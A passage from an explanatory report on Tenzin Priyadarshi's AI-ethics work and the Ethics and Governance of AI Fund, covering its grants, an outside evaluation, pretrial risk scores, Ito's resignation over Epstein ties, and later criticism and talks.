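Priyadarshi came closest to an answer on The Good Robot, a podcast recorded during the pandemic. When the hosts asked what technology should optimise for, he replied that society "doesn't have an agreement on shared values". He instead proposed a process in which companies bring a diverse group into the design stage and do not leave questions of wellbeing "just to technical folks". The Council's participatory design develops the same idea further. Council member Jim Dratwa warned against letting any small group, however expert, define the common good for others.

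A diverse group may still disagree. Teenagers might prefer recommender A while their parents prefer C, and neither Priyadarshi nor the Council explained whose view should then prevail. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem at the 2018 conference, in the slot before Priyadarshi's talk. According to his abstract in the AIES programme, good values can conflict in ordinary decisions, such as where a car should drive within its lane, with no right answer or broad consensus.

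Priyadarshi's favourite example of this difficulty is a self-driving car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. He said that most Americans would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, while people in Asia would spare that rider for having followed the rules. He cited no figures for this in either podcast. In 2022 he applied a Buddhist view to such cases, saying that one should respect a life for its potential and not for what the person has done. That is a reason not to punish the rider without a helmet, but it could also favour the young over the old, a bias he had criticised a moment earlier.

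Measurement is another obstacle. A video service can count viewing time to the second, but it can't measure as precisely whether somebody's evening was well spent. On The Good Robot, Priyadarshi said he was not against numbers, but warned that people who rely on them tend to work only where metrics exist. He listed happiness, wellbeing and civic trust among the things that nobody can yet measure well. This is a serious problem for ethics as optimization in the literal sense, because the calculation leaves out any goal that has no number. The Council on Extended Intelligence added that personal growth can be painful, so a recommender that maximised short-term wellbeing might steer people away from it.

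Priyadarshi wanted to balance numbers with stories and other qualitative evidence. The video service could interview its users, for example, and let their answers overrule the score. That seems sensible, but the people interpreting the interviews would then make the decision, and the company would still have to choose those people.

Priyadarshi complained in both podcasts about virtue signalling, in which technology companies talk about ethics to improve their image. A company could announce that it cares about wellbeing but give wellbeing a weight of 1%, and its users would have no way of knowing. He called for "radical honesty", and told the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab about a meeting with technology leaders during his time at Stanford. He had asked them which of their current products they would be completely comfortable letting their children or grandchildren use, and there "wasn't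 a single product in the room". He named nobody, so readers cannot check the story. If it is accurate, though, these leaders already doubted their products and were building them anyway, so more reflection at the design stage might not have changed much. Outside testing like the kind Rahwan's group planned with TuringBox would protect users better, because it does not depend on a company's honesty.

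Priyadarshi was clearer about what happens when nobody takes responsibility for the weights. He imagined an official who would like to help someone get a loan but says the computer made the decision, as if no person had chosen what it should count.

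## What the Fund paid for and how it ended

In his talks, Priyadarshi called for people from outside engineering to have a say in the design of AI. The Fund granted $23,325,884 to 39 organisations towards the same goal, and 62% of that went to the two anchor institutions. Etulain and colleagues report that the Berkman Klein Center received $8,314,773 and the Media Lab $6,167,663. They put the amount raised at about $26 million and do not account for the remaining $2.7 million, which presumably covered running costs such as Hwang's post.

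The Fund made three kinds of grant:

| Kind of grant | Awards | Total | Share | How the Fund chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% | The donors picked both before the launch |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% | Through contacts of Hwang and the anchor institutions |
| AI and the News Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3% | Open call in 2019 |

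The anchor institutions' share was even larger at the start. Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first $7.6 million that July, with $5.9 million for the anchor institutions to work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million, including AI Now in New York, which studied bias and data collection, and Access Now in Brussels, which worked on Europe's new data protection law.

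The Media Lab spent some of its annual grant money on the Moral Machine and TuringBox, so the Fund supported at least two of the projects in the Ethics Initiative's archive. The lab also used the money to build Gobo, which gave people control over the algorithms that sort their social media feeds. The Berkman Klein Center used its grants to run a forum on privacy, cybersecurity and AI for state attorneys general and their staff, and 36 of their offices sent representatives.

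Network grants let the Fund act quickly on opportunities it already knew about. The largest, $750,000, helped start The Markup, a news organisation that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Two awards of $400,000 paid for COGSEC, a 2021 conference on disinformation. The evaluators list one under the University of Texas at Austin and the other under Hwang, whom they call the Fund's previous director. They do not say who approved the award listed under Hwang or whether he had already left the post.

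But organisations unknown to Hwang and the anchor institutions had no obvious way to get a grant until the 2019 challenge, which Berkman Klein Center staff described as an effort to shape AI's effects on news and information. Judging by the grant amounts, its winners included Tattle, an Indian fact-checking project that received $100,000. Tattle's founders quit their full-time jobs and turned the project into an organisation. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States, and academic institutions received 80% of the money. The evaluators thought the Fund could have done more for diversity and advised future donors to survey a field before choosing grantees or to set quotas.

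### Assembly, the Rio symposium and the joint course

Assembly, the existing fellowship for technology professionals, turned to AI with the Fund's support. Its fellows produced ten tools, frameworks and other proposals. The best known is the Data Nutrition Project, which designed a label for datasets, like the one on packaged food, so that engineers can see what is in the data before they train a system on it. The project later received its own funding of $230,000. Working with a New York cancer hospital, it found that none of the major dermatology datasets it assessed was representative in skin colour. Software trained on such data could miss disease in patients whose skin colour rarely appears in it.

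The three-day Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion drew more than 170 participants from over 40 countries to Rio de Janeiro in November 2017. Berkman Klein Center staff and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio hosted it for an international network of internet research centres. The Media Lab was not a host, but the two anchor institutions taught a course together in 2018 and 2019, "Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI". Neither seemed to still offer it by the time of the evaluation.

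There is no known record of Priyadarshi taking part in any of these three programmes. The Berkman Klein Center's list of collaborators and their work includes Ito, Zittrain and Rahwan but not him. He is also missing from the evaluation and from its bibliography of 256 publications and other materials, which lists Ito, Zittrain, Gasser and Rahwan as authors. The bibliography is a sample and could easily omit an adviser or guest speaker. But if he had led one of the Fund's main projects, his name would probably appear in these sources.

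### The letter on pretrial risk scores

The two institutions had more success together in a dispute over pretrial risk scores, which courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Software makes these predictions by comparing the defendant with people in past cases. The HAL project examined predictions of this kind.

An invented example shows how even a useful score can do harm. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing if released. The software labels 200 people high-risk, and 60 of them would miss it. That rate is 30%, three times the average, so the score is informative. But a judge who detained all 200 would jail 140 people who would have come to court, and would release 40 who would not. The judge also couldn't tell from the score whether a text message or a lift to the courthouse would have been enough for the other 60. Barabas, Ito, Zittrain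 and their co-authors raised this last objection in their 2018 paper.

Staff of the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center drew on this research in a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to investigate the advantages and disadvantages of pretrial risk assessment more thoroughly. According to Etulain and colleagues, the legislature then changed its bill in line with the letter's recommendations. No known record connects Priyadarshi with the letter.

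The evidence that the letter caused the change is thin. The evaluators rely on reports that the two institutions sent to the Fund in 2018 and on a January 2022 interview with Ito, so all their sources are from the side that wrote the letter. They don't seem to have interviewed any legislators. The order of events fits, and a letter from Harvard and MIT would carry weight in Boston, but other groups may have asked for the same thing. Comparing the bill's drafts with the letter, or getting a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, would provide better evidence than another interview with the people who wrote the letter.

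The Fund also paid others to study the scores. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a team of statisticians, received $300,000 and published several papers on them. Harvard's engineering school received $135,000 to test whether judges decide differently when they can see the main features behind a score. The school was still analysing the results when the evaluation came out. Those results would have been especially useful to lawmakers, because a score matters only through what judges do with it.

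### What the evaluators found

The Miami Foundation, which managed the Fund's money, hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to evaluate the Fund. The evaluators read more than 200 documents and interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached: 25 from grantees, three from the anchor institutions and two from outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, but only eight replied. The Fund had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its reasoning and had no targets from 2017 to judge it against.

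Ten grantees, a quarter of the total, linked specific changes in policy or company practice to their work. Fourteen gave examples of informing officials or companies. Seven, which had received $1,367,188 in total, reported nothing beyond their papers or prototypes. In a random sample of 45 academic works from this research, a third had at least 100 citations and almost a third had five or fewer.

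The evidence that the Fund's grantees influenced policy changes varies widely in quality. Amazon added a test for bias to one of its products and publicly credited the Oxford researchers who had used a grant from the Fund to devise it. A federal court in Pennsylvania agreed with arguments that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had made in a brief. In both cases, someone other than the grantee confirmed the influence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts used its $500,000 to hire a policy lawyer and campaign against face surveillance, and eight towns and cities in the state banned local government from using it. The campaign clearly helped, though nobody can say how many would have passed bans without it. The Mozilla Foundation listed changes at Pinterest, Twitter and Google but admitted that it was hard to attribute them directly to its fellows.

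A review like this can show how the Fund spent its money, what grantees produced and what they believe they achieved, but not how much would have happened anyway. It has no comparison group, and interest in AI ethics was growing elsewhere too. The universities of York and Helsinki, neither of them a grantee, were teaching the subject by 2022. The evaluators could have compared the winners of the 2019 challenge with applicants who narrowly lost, but that would have covered only 3% of the money, because the Fund chose all its other grantees without an open competition.

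Grantees also have a reason to exaggerate to a donor's agent. But the count could be too low. Some grantees told the evaluators that companies rarely admit to taking advice and that confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing their own influence.

The less flattering findings are easier to believe, because neither the Miami Foundation nor the grantees stood to gain from them. The evaluators concluded that the Fund's structure and incentives had not led to lasting collaboration between the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center. Nobody officially brought the grantees together, although the two institutions had promised the field a "common roof". People who knew the field disagreed about whether it had become a community.

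### Ito's resignation and the end of both programmes

The Media Lab received annual grants for 2017 and 2018, and the Berkman Klein Center received them for 2017 to 2019. The evaluators do not explain why the Media Lab got one fewer. The lab's last award came before the scandal that led to Ito losing his job, and no known source connects the scandal to the end of the lab's grants.

Ito resigned in September 2019 after the press revealed that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had supported projects at the Media Lab. Epstein had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution, and he died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. By 9 September, *Problems at MIT and its Media Lab Are Deeper Than Jeffrey Epstein* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019) already described Ito as the lab's deposed head. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. The firm reported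 in 2020 that Epstein had given MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017 and that senior officials who approved the gifts had made "significant mistakes of judgment", as MIT Technology Review reported. The student newspaper, The Tech, gives the same total in *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026).

Priyadarshi's name came up only in January 2026, when the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents. The emails reported in The Tech's *MIT Buddhist Chaplain Tenzin Priyadarshi corresponded with Jeffrey Epstein about donations* (2026) concern money for a different organisation, the Prajnopaya Institute, a Buddhist nonprofit he founded and directs. Ito recommended Priyadarshi to Epstein in May 2015, and the three men met at the Media Lab in March 2016. In 2017 Education Advance, a charity that Epstein largely financed, gave the institute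 $50,000 towards a planned retreat centre. The reported emails do not link this gift to the Fund or the Ethics Initiative, and the Goodwin Procter report does not mention it.

Linda Krause, another Buddhist chaplain at MIT, denied that Priyadarshi had solicited money from Epstein, but The Tech says the emails contradict her. In the messages it quotes, Ito, not Priyadarshi, asks whether Epstein would pay for a property. Priyadarshi sent Epstein a listing for a house and offered to look for others once he knew Epstein's preferences. Krause also said that the institute returned the whole gift in 2019, after learning that the charity's money came from Epstein. In 2017, Priyadarshi and Epstein had discussed the charity's wish for a press release, so Priyadarshi knew then that Epstein was in contact with the charity, but the quoted emails don't show that he knew who was paying. He did not respond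 to The Tech's request for comment.

In the same emails, Ito recommended Priyadarshi in May 2015 and wrote that they were working on "a meeting about cognitive machines and man". This was almost a year before the symposium of April 2016, and it gives some support to the longer biography's claim that the programme was already dealing with AI in 2015. Ito did not mention a fund in the recommendation.

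The Ethics Initiative also ended in 2019, according to The Tech's dates. Priyadarshi still held the title of director in April of that year. The MIT Media Lab's notice that the Dalai Lama Center was continuing the work is undated, so the handover may have come before or after Ito left. No known source gives a reason for the handover.

The Fund closed more gradually. Etulain and colleagues count nine new grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019, plus one they could not date. The Fund had practically stopped choosing grantees by the end of 2019, and the last project finished in 2022. The Initiative's application page is still online but lists no open calls. Several grantees continued after the Fund closed, including The Markup, which had raised $25 million by the end of its grant, and a conference on fairness in machine learning that had started as a small workshop.

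### Ochigame's criticism

In December 2019, three months after Ito's resignation, Rodrigo Ochigame argued in The Intercept that academic AI ethics had served the technology industry. Ochigame had been a graduate student researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group. Ochigame wrote that talk of ethics helped companies present voluntary principles as an alternative to binding laws, and that universities made this look respectable.

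Some facts about the Fund fit the charge. Hoffman, one of the main donors, sat on Microsoft's board, and Hwang came from Google. In 2018 people from both anchor institutions attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to advise him on AI and content moderation before he testified to Congress. Some researchers the Fund supported later took jobs at Google and Facebook.

The Fund's leaders described the opposite aim. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", which increasingly meant large companies, and the evaluators report that the founders intended the Fund as a counterweight. Neither statement is a direct reply to Ochigame. The list of grants is a better answer, because the Fund paid for campaigns that companies had little reason to welcome. The ACLU won legal bans on face surveillance, and the Electronic Frontier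 Foundation helped win a New York law that makes the police disclose their surveillance tools.

That answers a claim about the Fund as a whole, but Ochigame was criticising academic research. The four advocacy organisations received about 5% of the money, and the anchor institutions received twelve times as much. The anchor institutions' clearest policy success was the letter to the Massachusetts legislature requesting further study, not a ban. That was a reasonable request if the evidence was unsettled, though a company selling the software could have accepted it more easily than a ban.

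Access Now, one of the Fund's grantees, later reached a similar view of voluntary bodies. It had joined the technology companies' Partnership on AI but resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Priyadarshi's complaints about virtue signalling are also close to Ochigame's argument, although he has mostly directed them at companies rather than universities.

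### Priyadarshi's work on AI since 2019

Priyadarshi still runs the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and remains a Buddhist chaplain at MIT, although a university spokesperson told The Tech that he is not an MIT employee. The center's home page now features a topic called "AI, Humanity and Time". His longer biography also lists a fellowship at a Taiwanese think tank on democracy and technology, and teaching at a university in Taipei.

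Priyadarshi's fullest recent statement on AI is a conversation with Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, which Nugent (2025) reported in *DenAI Summit* that October. Priyadarshi said he had spent 15 years looking for ways to promote "ethical imagination" because traditional ethics teaching was not getting very far. Engineers around him believed new technology could solve all the world's problems, and he thought they often designed solutions before working out what the problem was.

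Much of the talk was about cities. He said governments are often 10 to 15 years behind technology and end up as consumers of products that nobody designed with their residents in mind. He advised city leaders to ask how a system benefits people in the short and long term, and to involve residents as co-designers. He also thought AI could help rebuild trust by showing officials in real time what people like, dislike and disagree about. He joked that Bhutan's national happiness questionnaire makes people less happy by question 20, and said he preferred a few good questions to a long survey.

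Real-time feedback could help a city notice that a new bus route is failing. But it favours quick reactions, which Priyadarshi had criticised in social media a few minutes earlier, when he described people checking every ten minutes for approval of their photos. A city would still need a slower way to hear from residents who don't respond or who change their minds.

He also proposed AI tools that teach people to notice their own biases. He thought they might do better than existing training simply because they could reach more people. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a bias, so the idea has the same problem as his earlier proposal to optimise for wellbeing. On privacy, he suggested starting from human dignity, because generations disagree about what should be private but most people agree that dignity deserves protection.

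The longer biography says that Priyadarshi has recently called for "AI civic preparedness", meaning tools and public forums that would help citizens understand AI before they adopt it or make policy on it. He argues that society was unprepared for the polarisation and mental illness that came with social media and will take a long time to recover. The biography cites the report of the Denver talk, but the phrase does not appear there. The talk does include the comparison with social media and the call to involve residents, so the idea is plausibly his, though no known speech or article of his uses the term.

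In 2026 Priyadarshi spoke on a panel called "Faith, Ethics, and Artificial Intelligence" at a workshop for religious leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page *2026 Religion and Foreign Policy Workshop* (2026). The other speakers were Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the council, and Jennifer Louie, an adviser on AI safety at the United Nations Development Programme. According to the longer biography, somebody asked him about an AI company founder and a designer who were planning a device to curb young people's addiction to social media. He compared the plan to the head of a drug cartel offering to run a rehabilitation programme for young people, and said he had not personally seen any effort to improve the culture or incentives among these companies' leaders.
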